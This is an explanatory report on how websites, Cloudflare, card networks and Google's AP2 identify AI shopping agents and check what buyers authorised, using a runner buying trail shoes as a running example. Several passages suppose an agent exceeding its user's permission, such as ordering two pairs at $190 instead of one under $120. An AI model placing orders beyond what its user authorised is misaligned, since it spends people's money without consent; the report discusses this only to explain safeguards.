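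Google, one of the large operators already signing requests by April 2026, has been notably cautious about signatures, even though one of its engineers is co-writing the draft. In May it published instructions for checking its signatures, but it signed only some requests and called the work experimental. It told sites to keep relying on IP addresses and domain records by default and to treat signatures as a supplement.

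Meta seems to have started signing requests in October. Rijo (2026), in *Meta's Muse agent gains a signed ID in a quiet test*, reports that Jérôme Segura, who runs threat research at DataDome, had seen signatures on requests from the Muse agent and a Meta crawler since about 12 October. Meta had not announced the change, and at the end of the month its public documentation still described only checks based on IP addresses.

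Segura called the number of signed requests "relatively small" but gave no count. He concluded that sites still need to fingerprint browsers. DataDome sells bot detection and so benefits from that conclusion, but Google also assumes in its advice that signatures are not enough yet. Segura's post is the closest thing to an independent measurement of adoption, but it covers only one company's agents as seen by one vendor. Nobody appears to have published the share of shopping-agent traffic that carries a valid signature.

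That share may stay well below 100% even if every large operator joins in. *Know Your Agent* (Loosemore, 2026), a briefing for public services and established businesses, points out that some agents work inside the user's own browser or phone, where a site may be unable to tell them from the customer. Signing is harder there because an operator can't safely put one secret key into a program that millions of people install, since any of them could copy it.

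### Progress towards a standard

Cloudflare proposed Web Bot Auth in May 2025 and began using it in its verified-bots programme that July. According to the IETF's *Web Bot Auth (webbotauth)* history, the IETF chartered a working group on 23 October 2025 and gave it until 30 April 2026 to submit the signing specification for approval. The group missed that deadline by months and did not adopt Meunier and Major's draft until 1 September.

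The details are still changing. The Signature-Agent header was optional in August and became compulsory in September. The current version expires on 5 March 2027 unless a newer one replaces it.

Even a finished standard would leave much of the merchant's problem unsolved. The group's IETF charter covers authenticating agents, but not authenticating their users or tracking the reputation of bots. It also excludes access to content that isn't meant for people, such as APIs, which are among the first things Cloudflare expects agents to buy with its wallets. The same signatures can work on API requests, but the group isn't writing its standard for them.

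Other parts of the IETF are looking at the link between agents and users. In *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?*, Flanagan (2026) writes that identifying agents was a recurring theme of the IETF's November meeting in San Francisco. The group responsible for OAuth, a standard that lets people give one program limited access to their account with another, discussed it, and an exploratory session covered tracing what agents do with the authority people delegate to them. Flanagan notes that much of the discussion wasn't new, since standards groups have worked on delegation and accountability for decades.

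## Cloudflare's case for linking agents to accounts

A shop can use a valid Web Bot Auth signature to identify the operator that sent a request, but not which of the operator's customers asked for it. Cloudflare argues that merchants often need to know the customer too. In *Cloudflare's new plan for AI agents*, Gupta (2026) reports Matthew Prince's view that agents need "a face" online. The comparison fits cloudflare.pay quite well, because a shopkeeper can recognise a face and remember whether that person paid last time without knowing their name.

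### One free trial per customer

Papper makes the argument with free trials, which one person can claim many times over by sending dozens of agents.

Suppose a weather-data company gives every new customer $5 of free data. One customer in twenty goes on to subscribe, and a subscriber is worth $200, so each trial costs $5 and brings in $10 on average. Forty people then try the service through agents. Thirty-nine claim one trial each, but the fortieth runs 41 agents and claims a trial for every one. The company gives away 80 trials at a cost of $400. It still has only forty possible subscribers, who bring in $400 on average, so one person's extra trials have wiped out its expected profit.

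If the company can't tell that the 41 agents belong to one person, it can either refuse trials to all agents, which denies them to 39 honest users, or keep offering trials and make nothing. With cloudflare.pay, it could offer one trial per account. The 41 agents would carry names under the same handle, and the company would turn down every claim after the first. Showing the names is optional, so the company would also have to refuse trials to unnamed agents to stop the abuser from leaving them off. Honest users would then have a good reason to identify their agents.

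Papper's own post suggests charging for the trial instead. If the data costs two cents a request, an agent can test the service five times for ten cents without opening an account, and the company loses nothing when the same person sends forty more agents. Small x402 payments therefore weaken the free-trial argument for anything sold by the request. The argument is stronger for software that takes a week to evaluate, or for a shoe shop with a discount on first orders. Merchants have other reasons to recognise a customer, such as giving a regular buyer a lower price or letting it pay at the end of the month.

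Linking agents to accounts works only as well as Cloudflare limits the number of accounts each person can open. If opening a second account takes two minutes, somebody who wants 41 trials may open 41 accounts.

### The comparison with VPNs

Papper compares agents without a name to VPN users, who "need to prove themselves more". By that comparison, merchants should ask these agents for extra proof but need not turn them all away.

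This builds on Cloudflare's argument in April that telling people from bots doesn't solve a site's problems, because "there are wanted bots and there are unwanted humans". Its examples include a company founder whose browser summarises the news and an enthusiast who automates the purchase of concert tickets that go on sale at night. Some companies send their employees' traffic through a security proxy, so their visits can look unusual too. A site that blocks all unusual traffic will lose some of these visitors and still let in a person with a stolen card.

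When a visitor uses a VPN, the shop is missing one clue but can ask for others. It might ask the visitor to solve a puzzle or log in, and then treat them like anyone else. Similarly, a shop could let an unnamed agent read the product pages and buy shoes at full price, but require payment in advance and withhold the first-order discount. The agent might also present an anonymous credential, which shows that its holder has some property without revealing who the holder is.

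The comparison with VPNs understates how hard it is for agents' users to satisfy a shop's checks. A VPN replaces only the visitor's internet address, but a remote agent also replaces the customer's browser and the customer, so the shop has much less to check. A VPN user can also switch the VPN off briefly if the shop insists, while someone who switches off an agent has to do the shopping themselves. A shop that asks unnamed agents for proof they can't supply makes identification compulsory in practice, even though Cloudflare calls it optional.

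### The Intermediation Principle

Cloudflare published a fuller version of its case on 5 November 2026, in Bryan Becker's position paper *Agents aren't humans (but they kinda are)*. Rijo reports that Becker focuses mainly on agents that take a person's instructions and control a computer or browser in the cloud.

Becker treats a remote agent as an intermediary, meaning that the site sees the agent instead of the user. Sites could once block VPNs without serious loss. A site that can't do the same with agents has to decide whether to trust them without direct information about their users.

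He calls his answer the Intermediation Principle. Under it, the business relationship between a user and a site, and the security duties of everyone involved, should stay in force "regardless of intermediation". Sites should be able to "recognize, serve, and hold accountable" a user who comes through an agent, as they could if the user came directly.

The runner's loyalty discount, earned over several years, would still apply when an agent places the order. If the shop has banned another customer for repeatedly returning worn-out shoes, the ban should hold when that customer sends an agent. Under the security half of the principle, the runner would still have to protect a password, and the shop would still have to watch for stolen cards.

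Becker wants the agent and its operator to be recognisable and accountable as well, "because an Agent can do what no User could". Agents work around the clock and in parallel, and they keep waiting through delays that would make a person give up. Sites have planned their capacity and their business around human limits. A runner might look at ten pairs of shoes in an evening, whereas an agent shopping for that runner could reload every product page all night in case a price falls. The shop needs somebody to complain to about that, and the operator can more easily change how the agent behaves than the runner can.

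The principle supports identification much better at the points where sites already asked for it, such as logging in, claiming a discount or buying on credit, than it does for browsing. Before agents, anyone could browse an online shop without giving a name. If the relationship is to stay the same, a user who sends an agent to look at shoes shouldn't have to give one either. A cloudflare.pay name shown at every shop would also let two shops compare records and find that they had the same visitor, which direct visits usually didn't allow. Cloudflare could point out that sites already recognised many direct visitors by IP address or browser fingerprint, but that only justifies recognising a returning visitor, not learning who the visitor is.

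### Fourteen problems for websites

Becker lists 14 problems that agents create for sites, including disputed purchases, password abuse and articles that agents read without anyone seeing an advertisement. Rijo reports that nearly all of them harm websites. Cloudflare's customers are the websites, so it naturally focuses on the harm to them.

Linking agents to accounts would help with some of these problems far more than others. In a disputed purchase, the shop could trace the order to an account and refuse that account's next order, but it still couldn't show that the runner had approved two pairs at $190 each.

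Password abuse fits Cloudflare's case better. A thief can give a stolen password to a well-known agent service and have the agent log in. That login carries the same valid signature as honest customers' logins, so the shop needs a way to single out one user, which Cloudflare wants to provide.

Attribution also helps with the related problem of recognising loyal customers, which most shops would like to solve even if nobody ever cheated them.

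Lost advertising is a stronger argument for Cloudflare's payment and blocking tools than for its ID. A news site earns money when people see the ads beside an article. If an agent reads the article and summarizes it for its user, nobody sees the ads, and the site doesn't recover that money by learning whose agent it was. The site can charge the agent or block it without knowing whose it is.

### How much identity a handle provides

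Becker also sets out a four-level scale of user identity. A scale makes sense because a merchant usually has options between knowing nothing about a user and knowing the user's legal name.

Judging by the August rules, a cloudflare.pay handle would fall between those extremes, because it would let a merchant recognise a returning account without learning who owns it.

How much a merchant can learn from a handle would vary by agent. A merchant learns nothing from a reserved handle if the agent doesn't disclose it. If a company reserves its own well-known name, the merchant gets a strong hint of the owner's identity, though not proof. Identity checks on funded wallets might eventually make handles stronger evidence, but merchants would benefit only if they knew a check had taken place.

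### Acting against one user of a shared agent

A day before Becker's paper, Cloudflare announced tools that its customers could use that week, which Marina Elmore and Nicole Justus described in *See the agents, set the terms* (2026). The most relevant one lets a site act against a single account without blocking the agent that the account uses.

Cloudflare's case for linking agents to accounts depends on a Hashed User ID. A hash is a calculation that turns an input, such as a username, into a code of fixed length. The same input always gives the same code, but nobody can run the calculation backwards to recover the username. A site can therefore recognise an account by its code without writing the username into its security rules.

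AiSeek's *Cloudflare adds personal-agent analytics across security and account-abuse tools* (2026) describes the tools around it. They belong to Account Abuse Protection, a Cloudflare product that looks for fraud in logins and sign-ups. Suppose a thief uses an agent to get into the runner's account at the shoe shop:

1. The shop's login record shows that a personal agent submitted the login, and which agent it was.
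2. A fraud analyst at the shop opens the account's overview page, which lists the agents that have acted for it before. The runner has always used a different one.
3. The analyst writes a rule for the shop's web application firewall, the filter that Cloudflare runs in front of the site, and the rule names the account's Hashed User ID.
4. The firewall applies the rule to that account. Everyone else who uses the same agent can go on shopping.

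The runner may have switched to a new agent, so an unfamiliar one isn't proof of theft. The rule also needs care because the runner owns the account. If the firewall blocks everything the account does, it stops both the runner and the thief until the shop resolves the matter.

AiSeek doesn't say who computes the hash, though it is presumably Cloudflare, because its firewall has to match the code to incoming requests. AiSeek also doesn't say whether a person gets the same code at every site. If Cloudflare hashed only an email address, the runner would have the same code at the shoe shop and the pharmacy, and anyone with both sets of records could match them. Cloudflare could prevent this by including a different secret value for each site in the calculation. The secret would also stop outsiders from hashing a list of likely email addresses and looking for matches. The tool would still work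 as well with different codes, because each shop only needs to recognise its own customers.

The privacy gain is modest because the shop normally has the customer's name and address in its own order records. The hash mainly keeps those details out of the security system, and the analyst doesn't need a name to write the rule.

A more serious limit is that the code stands for an account at the site, so the agent has to log in or sign up first. A news site whose articles are open to everyone has no account to act against. A person who opens 41 accounts at the weather-data company to collect 41 trials presumably gets 41 codes. Analysts can search for accounts that have used several AI assistants, but that won't show them that one person has many accounts. The Hashed User ID is therefore a good answer to password abuse but a poor one to the free-trial problem Papper began with.

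### Seeing agents and setting rules for them

Sites can use the other November controls without customer accounts. Cloudflare's analytics now have a category called Personal Assistants, which separates these agents from other bots. A site owner can see which agents visit and how many requests each makes. Selecting an agent shows the pages it requested, the networks it came from and how the server responded. The shoe shop could then see whether an agent is reading product pages or trying the login form hundreds of times, although AiSeek notes that the tools don't decide whether a request is harmful.

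Owners can also set a general rule for agents and a separate one for each agent that Cloudflare supports. They can allow an agent, block it only on pages with ads, or block it altogether.

The middle option continues a policy from the summer. Cloudflare's *Your site, your rules* (2026) divided AI traffic into search crawlers, agents and crawlers that collect training data. It said that from 15 September, sites new to Cloudflare would by default block agents and training crawlers on pages that display ads, but would still let search crawlers read them. Cloudflare reasoned that an ad shows the owner meant a person to see the page. Since November, it has asked owners who add a site whether they earn money from such pages, and uses the answer to suggest settings.

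These defaults are slightly at odds with Becker's claim that blocking stops working once most traffic comes from agents, but the two are compatible if blocking stays selective. A news site loses little by blocking an agent that would never have seen its ads, and the user may still visit to read the article, whereas a shop that blocks an agent loses a sale. A new shoe shop that also shows ads beside its products has reason to check this setting, because the default would block agents that come to buy.

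### The Trusted Agent Delegation coalition

Becker's longer-term proposal is a coalition called Trusted Agent Delegation. Delegation here means giving an agent some authority to act for a user, such as permission to buy shoes. Cloudflare wants open standards that would let an agent prove what it is and who it works for, and the coalition would take that work to standards bodies, including the IETF.

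Rijo reported on 8 November that Cloudflare had not named the members, and no list appears to have come out by early December. The membership matters because when the runner gives an order to an agent that OpenAI or Meta operates, the operator knows which customer gave it, but Cloudflare and the shop don't. A standard for passing that information on would achieve little if the large operators didn't join. They may choose not to, because telling every shop which customer is visiting could harm their users' privacy and would give away knowledge about those customers that an operator might prefer to keep.

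AiSeek reports that Cloudflare promised further updates as it works with operators, which suggests it sees the problem. It named three things still to develop: ways to pass on information about the user without invading privacy, to judge a user's or agent's reputation, and to establish who is accountable. Those are most of the difficult parts, so in November the coalition had a goal but had not yet worked out how to reach it.

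It also needs a suitable group within the IETF. The group standardising Web Bot Auth can't do all of the work, because its charter excludes user authentication. Another group on Flanagan's list works on identity for software that runs across several systems. The closest match to the coalition's aim is probably an exploratory session at the IETF's November meeting, called Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT). The IETF holds these "Birds of a Feather" sessions to see whether there is enough interest in a subject to start formal work, which usually takes years.

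Flanagan left the meeting wondering why people want to identify agents at all, and what it would mean for the people behind them. Cloudflare's answer is that sites need to recognise customers and deal with abusers. A site often has to single out one user to do that, but it doesn't always have to know who the user is. A standard could be designed to let sites do the first without the second.

### Whether the November plans replace the August ID

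The November tools mostly bypass cloudflare.pay. They use a customer's existing shop account, so neither the customer nor the agent needs an account with Cloudflare. The coalition has the same goal as the August ID but would pursue it through standards other companies could also use.

| | cloudflare.pay | Hashed User ID | Trusted Agent Delegation |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it links the agent to | An account at Cloudflare | The customer's account at one site | The user the agent works for |
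| Whether other sites can recognise the user | Yes, if the agent shows its name | Not clear | Not decided |
| Who has to take part | The agent's owner and the merchant | A site that uses Account Abuse Protection | Probably operators and sites |
| Status in early December 2026 | Names open for reservation only | In use | Coalition announced, no standard |

The August ID could still be useful because, unlike the Hashed User ID, it lets a shop recognize a user who has never opened an account there. An agent needs this when it tries out ten data services in an afternoon. If the coalition produces a standard for naming the user behind an agent, a cloudflare.pay handle might become one of several names an agent could present.

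In August, however, Cloudflare was looking to the x402 Foundation, which mainly works on payments, for identity formats, while Becker's coalition is taking its work to the IETF. If the two bodies settle on different formats, Cloudflare will have to support both or choose between them. People who reserved a handle in August don't yet know which kind of identity it will carry.

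## Agents vouched for by Visa and Mastercard

Becker's coalition may need years to agree on how to identify the user behind an agent. Visa and Mastercard can start sooner, because the banks that issue their cards already know who their customers are. Both companies argue that card networks, which already approve cards and settle disputes over them, should also approve AI shopping agents.

Visa launched the Trusted Agent Protocol, which it developed with Cloudflare, on 14 October 2025. The same day, Mastercard published a framework for merchants under Agent Pay, a programme it had announced that April.

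### The case for the card networks

According to Visa's *From bot to buyer*, agents' purchases often set off fraud systems that shops and banks built for human customers. A shop can't easily tell whether a visitor is a crawler, a fraudster or a customer's shopping agent, and the card networks are well placed to help.

Banks normally check a customer's identity before they open an account. If the runner's bank has done this, the shop selling trail shoes doesn't have to repeat the check. Cloudflare didn't ask for a similar check when it let people reserve names.

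The networks also have contracts with everyone involved. A merchant that takes Visa cards and the bank that issued the runner's card have both agreed to follow Visa's rules, so Visa can make rules for agents' purchases that bind them both, whereas web standards are voluntary. For now, merchants choose whether to check agents' signatures. *Get In, Decide, Prove* (2026), a benchmark of merchants' readiness for agents, notes that such schemes work only where a merchant has adopted them.

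Card payments can also be reversed. Mastercard's *Level 1 Agentic Commerce*, a guide for merchants, says the usual chargeback rights apply when an agent pays, so the runner has more protection than with a plain stablecoin payment.

But the bank has checked only whoever runs the agent, and a customer with a clean record can still use a badly made agent. So the networks have had to start vetting the software too.

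### How Visa approves an agent

An operator first applies to Visa Intelligent Commerce, Visa's programme for purchases by agents. VentureBeat's *Visa just launched a protocol to secure the AI shopping boom* reports that Visa vets each agent for trustworthiness and reliability, and that every approved agent gets its own signing key. Visa lists the public keys in a directory it runs.

The directory is Visa's main addition to Web Bot Auth, in which each operator otherwise publishes its own key. A shop that finds an agent's key in Visa's directory knows that Visa has approved the agent.

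Visa's *Trusted Agent Protocol* (2025), the introduction to its sample code, goes further and says a merchant can verify that the agent "has the user's permission to act". That claim is too strong while the agent is only browsing, because the agent signs with its own key, not the runner's, and the shop has only the operator's word that the runner sent it. Visa's vetting makes that word more believable, and Visa checks with the runner before a payment.

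### Buying the shoes with a Visa card

Suppose Visa has approved the runner's agent, and the runner has added a Visa card to it. The agent asks the shop for its page of size 43 trail shoes and signs the request with the tag `agent-browser-auth`, which means it is browsing rather than buying. The shop, or a network company such as Cloudflare, fetches the agent's key from Visa's directory and checks the signature.

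The signature covers the shop's domain and the page's path. Cloudflare's *Accept agent traffic without getting scraped*, a page about an experimental toolkit for merchants, says that in practice Visa's path includes whatever follows the question mark in the URL, so the signature also protects details such as the shoe size.

If the runner has agreed, the agent can also tell the shop whom it is shopping for. Visa's introduction mentions an email address, a phone number, a loyalty number, and a reference code for a card the shop already has on file. Mastercard's *Level 2 Agentic Commerce*, which covers both networks' schemes, describes a signed record from Visa that identifies the customer, along with optional details about the customer's device and location. If the shop finds the runner's identifier in its own records, it can apply the loyalty discount.

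The agent signs these details and the request with the same key, and both include the same single-use nonce. A thief therefore can't copy the runner's details from one request and attach them to another.

Visa keeps the agent's key separate from the customer's identity. This fits Web Bot Auth's rule against tying a key to a person better than giving an individual a cloudflare.pay name would. Whoever runs the agent still gives up some privacy. Mastercard lists tracking across merchants as a risk of these identifiers, and its remedy is to tell merchants to use them only for their intended purpose, which doesn't technically prevent tracking.

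The agent finds a pair for $115. Before it can pay, Visa asks the runner to approve with a passkey, a secret key on the runner's phone or computer, which the runner unlocks with a fingerprint, face scan or PIN. Visa then issues a payment token, a number that stands in for the real card number. In Cloudflare's sample order, for headphones costing $431.93 with tax, Visa limited the token to one merchant and one amount.

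At the checkout, the agent changes its tag to `agent-payer-auth` and types the token into the ordinary card fields. It also sends a signed hash of the card number, expiry date and security code. The shop hashes the card details it received through the form and compares the two hashes. If a malicious script on the page has swapped the card number, the hashes won't match, and the shop should decline the order.

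The shop sends the token to its usual payment company, along with a cryptogram, a code that Visa computes for that one transaction. Apple Pay works in much the same way. The bank can still refuse the payment, for example if the runner doesn't have enough money.

The hash protects the card details but not the contents of the basket. If somebody changed the order from one pair to two, the hash would still match. The token's limit should catch that change, since Visa issued it for $115 and the shop would be charging $230. Neither the hash nor the limit would catch an order for size 41 at the same price. *Get In, Decide, Prove* notes that schemes like these don't show that the signed basket "matched the person's request".

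### Eight minutes and one use

To stop anyone from reusing a copied request, the networks require single-use nonces and make every signature expire within eight minutes. The verifier only has to remember each nonce for eight minutes, because after that it can reject any copy as expired.

Some of the published examples conflict with the rules. Lohe and Allen print a sample request that stays valid for an hour, and so does Mastercard, though merchants should block such a request under Mastercard's own checklist. The samples also leave the Signature-Agent entry unsigned, although the current draft of Web Bot Auth requires agents to sign it. Mastercard's sample code accepts only Visa's two tags, so a merchant that copied it would turn away Mastercard's agents.

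### Mastercard Agent Pay

Mastercard also registers agents before they can pay. In its guide, it says certification tests whether an agent:

- confirms who the user is and gets explicit permission before buying
- pays with tokens and never sees the real card number
- records and passes on exactly what the user asked for, including quantities and limits
- follows privacy rules

The shop checks a certified agent's signature in much the same way, against Mastercard's directory. A shop can tell browsing from buying by Visa's tags, but Mastercard uses a single tag, `Agent-pay-auth`, for both.

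Mastercard differs mainly in how it describes its tokens. In *Scaling agentic commerce with trust*, Mastercard's digital chief, Fourez (2025), explains that the company identifies each agent individually and then lets it pay with "agentic tokens". PPC Land's *Mastercard bets future payments run through AI agents instead of people* reports that these tokens leave a record of which agent made which payment. If one operator's agents started placing bad orders, the runner's bank could see that the orders all came from the same source, which an ordinary card number wouldn't reveal.

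To buy the shoes, the runner adds a Mastercard to the agent and authorises it to shop. The agent's operator asks Mastercard for a token, which may work only once, only at one merchant or only for a limited time. At the checkout, the agent enters the token, which is formatted to fit the shop's normal card fields. The shop's payment company exchanges the token with Mastercard for the real card details, and the runner's bank approves or declines the payment.

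In countries that require two-factor authentication, the operator has to get the runner's consent to the details of each purchase, including the merchant, the amount and the item. If the runner wants the agent to wait for a sale, the runner consents when setting up the order, not when the price drops. The leading operators use passkeys to get this consent. Mastercard is also developing Verifiable Intent, a signed record of what the user told the agent to do.

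Mastercard forbids certified agents to pay with a card that the runner has saved at the shop, even after logging in to the runner's account. If they did, the bank wouldn't know that an agent had made the purchase. The rule also keeps a thief who has the runner's shop password from using a certified agent to spend from the saved card. But Mastercard relies on the agents to follow the rule and tells merchants that they don't need to do anything, so the rule wouldn't stop an uncertified agent from using the saved card.

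### American Express

American Express runs its own network and usually issues the cards too, so it knows the cardholder directly. Visa and Mastercard depend on thousands of banks to issue their cards. In April 2026, American Express released a developer kit for its scheme, Agentic Commerce Experiences (ACE).

Mastercard describes a competing scheme in which cardholders use the American Express app to choose which agents may act for them. They can see every agent linked to their card, remove old ones, and review upcoming purchases by agents. American Express also covers cardholders for losses caused by a registered agent's mistakes.

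### Cloudflare as partner and rival

All three networks chose Web Bot Auth, Cloudflare's proposal. Cloudflare is useful to them because it can check agents' signatures for the many shops that already use its network. Lohe and Allen promised a rule that would let in every agent registered with Visa or Mastercard without shops having to configure the checks themselves.

Merchants may face more work than the networks suggest. When Visa launched the protocol, its product chief, Jack Forestell, spoke of "no-code functionality for merchants" (Visa, 2025). Cloudflare's toolkit page describes a four-week rollout, in which the slowest step is often enrolling with Visa through the merchant's bank or payment company. Forestell was talking about recognising agents, though, while the four weeks also cover payments and monitoring. The toolkit is experimental, and its developers advise against using it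 for live traffic.

Cloudflare began competing with its partners when it announced cloudflare.pay and its wallets in August 2026. If the runner's agent arrives with a Visa signature, a customer identifier and a payment token, the shop has little reason to ask for a cloudflare.pay name. The card networks may have no part in the sale if the agent has a cloudflare.pay name and pays in stablecoins.

Visa and Cloudflare are both building wallets for AI agents while working together on signatures. On 22 November, Cuy Sheffield, the head of Visa Crypto Labs, announced a new version of Visa's agent wallet, Visa CLI. PYMNTS's *Visa Uses Payment Credentials to Verify AI Agents* (2026) covered the launch.

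Cloudflare can support both approaches without much risk to its business, because a shop may pay it to filter traffic whichever identity an agent presents. It would lose more if the card networks chose a signing method it couldn't check.

### How the card schemes compare with cloudflare.pay

| | Visa and Mastercard | cloudflare.pay |
|---|---|---|
| Who is vetted | The agent, by the network; the cardholder, by a bank | Nobody at the reservation stage |
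| What the merchant sees | That the network approved the agent and, with consent, who the customer is | The account's name, if the agent shows it |
| Which payments it covers | Mainly the network's own cards | Stablecoins at first, through the linked wallet |
| Who may be left out | Uncertified agents and people without a suitable card | People without a Cloudflare account and perhaps agents hosted elsewhere |
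| Status in early December 2026 | In use, with few payments | Names open for reservation only |

The card schemes are better for the shoe shop on almost every row. The shop already takes cards, it needs a real name and address to send the parcel, and its customers expect to be able to dispute a payment.

The weather-data company, by contrast, charges two cents per request, which is too little for ordinary card payments. A cloudflare.pay name may be all the information it needs about a returning customer.

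If the company wants to offer one free trial per person, though, a card is probably a better check than a Cloudflare account. Someone might be able to open 41 Cloudflare accounts in an afternoon, but getting 41 bank cards means passing a bank's checks many times, unless the bank issues extra virtual card numbers. Somebody with two cards might also get two trials if each card has its own customer identifier, and the networks' guides for merchants don't make clear whether it does.

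### Pilots and real purchases in 2026

Many of the announcements describe cards or banks that are ready for agents, not purchases that agents have made. Mastercard enabled Citi and US Bank cardholders first and planned to include all its US cardholders by mid-November 2025. The number of enabled cardholders doesn't measure how many would ask an agent to pay.

Outside the United States, much of the activity has been testing. Mastercard reports live purchases with Krungthai Card in Thailand and Santander in Latin America. Several European banks have also completed live purchases, but not through a service that any cardholder could use. Biometric Update's *Identity sector moves to close trust gap in agentic commerce* quotes Mastercard as calling the European scenarios "controlled" and "consent-based".

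Visa has a similar programme, Agentic Ready, which it extended in May to Central and Eastern Europe, the Middle East and Africa so that banks there could test agents' purchases in controlled conditions (Visa, 2026). In April, Visa also began piloting another product, Intelligent Commerce Connect, with partners including Amazon's cloud business, and it aimed to open it more widely in June.

On 10 June, Visa (2026) announced a partnership with OpenAI to support Visa payments across OpenAI's products. It also announced a directory of Visa-verified agents and merchants, which would let an agent check that a shop is genuine before paying. By late October, Visa had nearly 50 AI partners in production and expected that number to double in the coming months, according to PYMNTS's *Visa Credentials Reach 5.2 Billion as Network Expands Into Agentic Commerce* (2026).

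Purchases by AI agents have grown much more slowly than partnerships. In September, Visa's chief executive, Ryan McInerney, said that people had adopted AI for shopping but not yet for payments (PYMNTS, *Visa CEO Says AI Shopping Has Arrived but Agentic Payments Haven’t*, 2026). *Visa targets more agentic commerce amid thin transactions* (Hobart-Williams, 2026) found little change in October's earnings call, although Visa saw promise in purchases between businesses. McInerney has an incentive to promote the market, so his admission is better evidence than a list of partners.

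It also helps explain a Visa survey from April, which found that nearly 47% of US shoppers used AI agents for at least one shopping task. Asking an agent to compare trail shoes counts as a task, even if the runner then pays in the usual way. Visa had forecast that agents would make millions of purchases by the 2026 holiday season. That season has just begun, and the number of partners doesn't show whether the forecast will come true.

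### Agents without a network's approval

Critics can object that these schemes favour card payments and operators the card networks approve. Visa sets the standards for its own directory, so an operator that Visa rejects cannot get its key listed there. A small developer may find certification harder than OpenAI does, and someone who runs an open-source agent at home may have no company to apply on their behalf.

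Mastercard acknowledges the last group, naming OpenClaw, Agent Zero and Hermes Agent as tools whose requests won't carry a network's approval. It tells merchants not to block agents "solely because they lack scheme registration". Instead, it says shops should treat these agents like any other online customer and run the usual checks, including 3-D Secure, in which the bank asks the cardholder to confirm a payment.

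Uncertified agents would still be at some disadvantage. In the same guide, Mastercard warns that an agent typically fails a standard 3-D Secure check because it can't answer the bank's question, and advises shops to skip the check only for certified agents. If the runner used OpenClaw, the bank might therefore stop a purchase that it would have allowed from a certified agent, unless the runner stepped in to confirm it. A newer version of 3-D Secure would reduce this disadvantage by letting the bank send the question to the runner's phone.

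Shops could also exclude well-known agents by accident. According to Mastercard's guide, ChatGPT signs with the general Web Bot Auth tag instead of a network's tag, so a shop that accepted only the networks' tags would reject it. Mastercard tells shops to accept both kinds of tag.

The networks reply that their schemes can work alongside other payment systems. Visa said at the launch that it was working with Coinbase to make its protocol compatible with x402, and a Visa spokesperson told Digital Transactions that other platforms "have the same goal in mind that we do". Cloudflare (2025) went further and said merchants could use the protocol to accept credit cards, debit cards, cryptocurrency or other payments from an agent.

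The reply is fair about the signatures, which don't require a card. But Visa also said its first specifications applied only to its own network. A shop that wants the bank's identity check, the limited token and the right to dispute a payment still needs a customer who pays by card.

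## Proof of what the buyer authorised

Visa can vouch for the runner's agent and a bank can vouch for the runner, but the agent could still order two pairs of shoes at $190 each. Some companies and researchers therefore think evidence of permission matters more than the agent's name. If the runner signed a limit of one pair for at most $120, somebody can check the order against that limit and refuse the $380 purchase, whichever agent sent it.

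In September 2025, Google announced the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), which it built around this idea. According to the *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation*, AP2 constrains agents "without them having to be inherently trustworthy". Shops may still accept only agents they know, but AP2 leaves that check to other systems.

### User, agent and permission

The idea has roots in an academic paper, *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South et al., 2025), which proposed extending OAuth and OpenID Connect, a login standard built on OAuth. An agent would carry three linked credentials: one identifying the user, one identifying the agent, and one recording what the user allows that agent to do. A cloudflare.pay name, as announced, would link an agent to an account but wouldn't include anything like the third credential.

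South and colleagues also dealt with the problem of translating permission given in ordinary language, such as "running shoes, size 42", into fixed rules that a program can check. The user should be able to review the result. AP2 has the same problem, and its rules handle some requests much better than others.

### AP2's two mandates

A mandate is a signed record of what a user authorised an agent to buy. The current version of AP2, 0.2, came out in April 2026 and has two kinds. The Checkout Mandate is for the merchant and covers what the agent may buy. The Payment Mandate is for the companies that handle the money, and covers how much the agent may pay, to whom and by what method. (Version 0.1 had three, called the intent, cart and payment mandates, and many articles still use those names.)

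Each kind of mandate can be open or closed. An open mandate sets conditions for an order that doesn't exist yet, while a closed one authorises a particular finished order.

| Mandate | Main contents | Who signs | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open Checkout | Acceptable products, quantities and shops; the agent's public key | The user | The merchant |
| Closed Checkout | The merchant's signed order and a hash of it | The user if present, otherwise the agent | The merchant |
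| Open Payment | Limits on amount, payee, payment method and date; the agent's public key | The user | The user's wallet provider and, for cards, the network |
| Closed Payment | The exact amount, payee and payment method; the same hash of the order | The user if present, otherwise the agent | The same companies and the merchant's payment processor |

The agent drafts the mandates. It sends any that need the user's signature to what AP2 calls a trusted surface, a screen that runs on code with no AI model. The surface could be a bank's app, the phone's own software or a separate part of the agent's app. It shows the user the terms and asks for approval, for example with a fingerprint.

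"The user" in the table covers more than one arrangement. In one, the trusted surface signs with a digital credential that belongs to the user. In another, the operator signs with its own key after the user approves, and the merchant has to trust that the operator asked. A "user-signed" mandate may therefore be only the operator's claim that someone approved it. In that case the merchant still needs to know who the operator is, so AP2 doesn't entirely remove the need for identity checks.

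The merchant also has to sign the order, including its products and price, before anyone can close a mandate. UCP's *AP2 Mandates* explains how this works in the Universal Commerce Protocol, a shopping standard that can incorporate AP2. The Checkout Mandate contains the whole order and the merchant's signature, so the buyer's signature covers both.

### Buying with the user present

Suppose the agent has found the runner's size 43 trail shoes for $115:

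1. The agent fills the basket, and the shop signs an order for one pair at $115.
2. The agent drafts both closed mandates and sends them to the trusted surface.
3. The runner looks at the shoes, the price and the card, and approves. The trusted surface signs both mandates.
4. The agent sends the Payment Mandate to the runner's wallet provider, which checks it and returns a payment token.
5. The agent sends the token and the Checkout Mandate to the shop.
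6. The shop checks the signature and makes sure the hash in the mandate matches the order it signed. Its payment processor checks that the token belongs to the same order.
7. The shop and the processor send back signed receipts.

The shop never checks the $120 limit, and it doesn't have to, because the runner has seen the price. If the agent adds a second pair after the runner approves, the hash changes, so the shop refuses the order.

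AP2's designers concede that an ordinary checkout page could often do this job, since the runner is there to approve the final order anyway. Mandates are more useful when the user isn't there.

### Buying while the user is away

The runner now wants a pair for a friend and asks the agent for "running shoes, size 42, under $120, by Friday". The runner approves two open mandates on Saturday 5 December and leaves the agent to buy the shoes.

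| The runner's words | The rule in the mandates | Who checks it |
|---|---|---|
| "Running shoes, size 42" | One item from a list of acceptable product codes | The shop |
| "Under $120" | A payment of at most 11,999 cents | The wallet provider and, for cards, the network |
| "By Friday" | A payment date no later than 11 December | The wallet provider and, for cards, the network |

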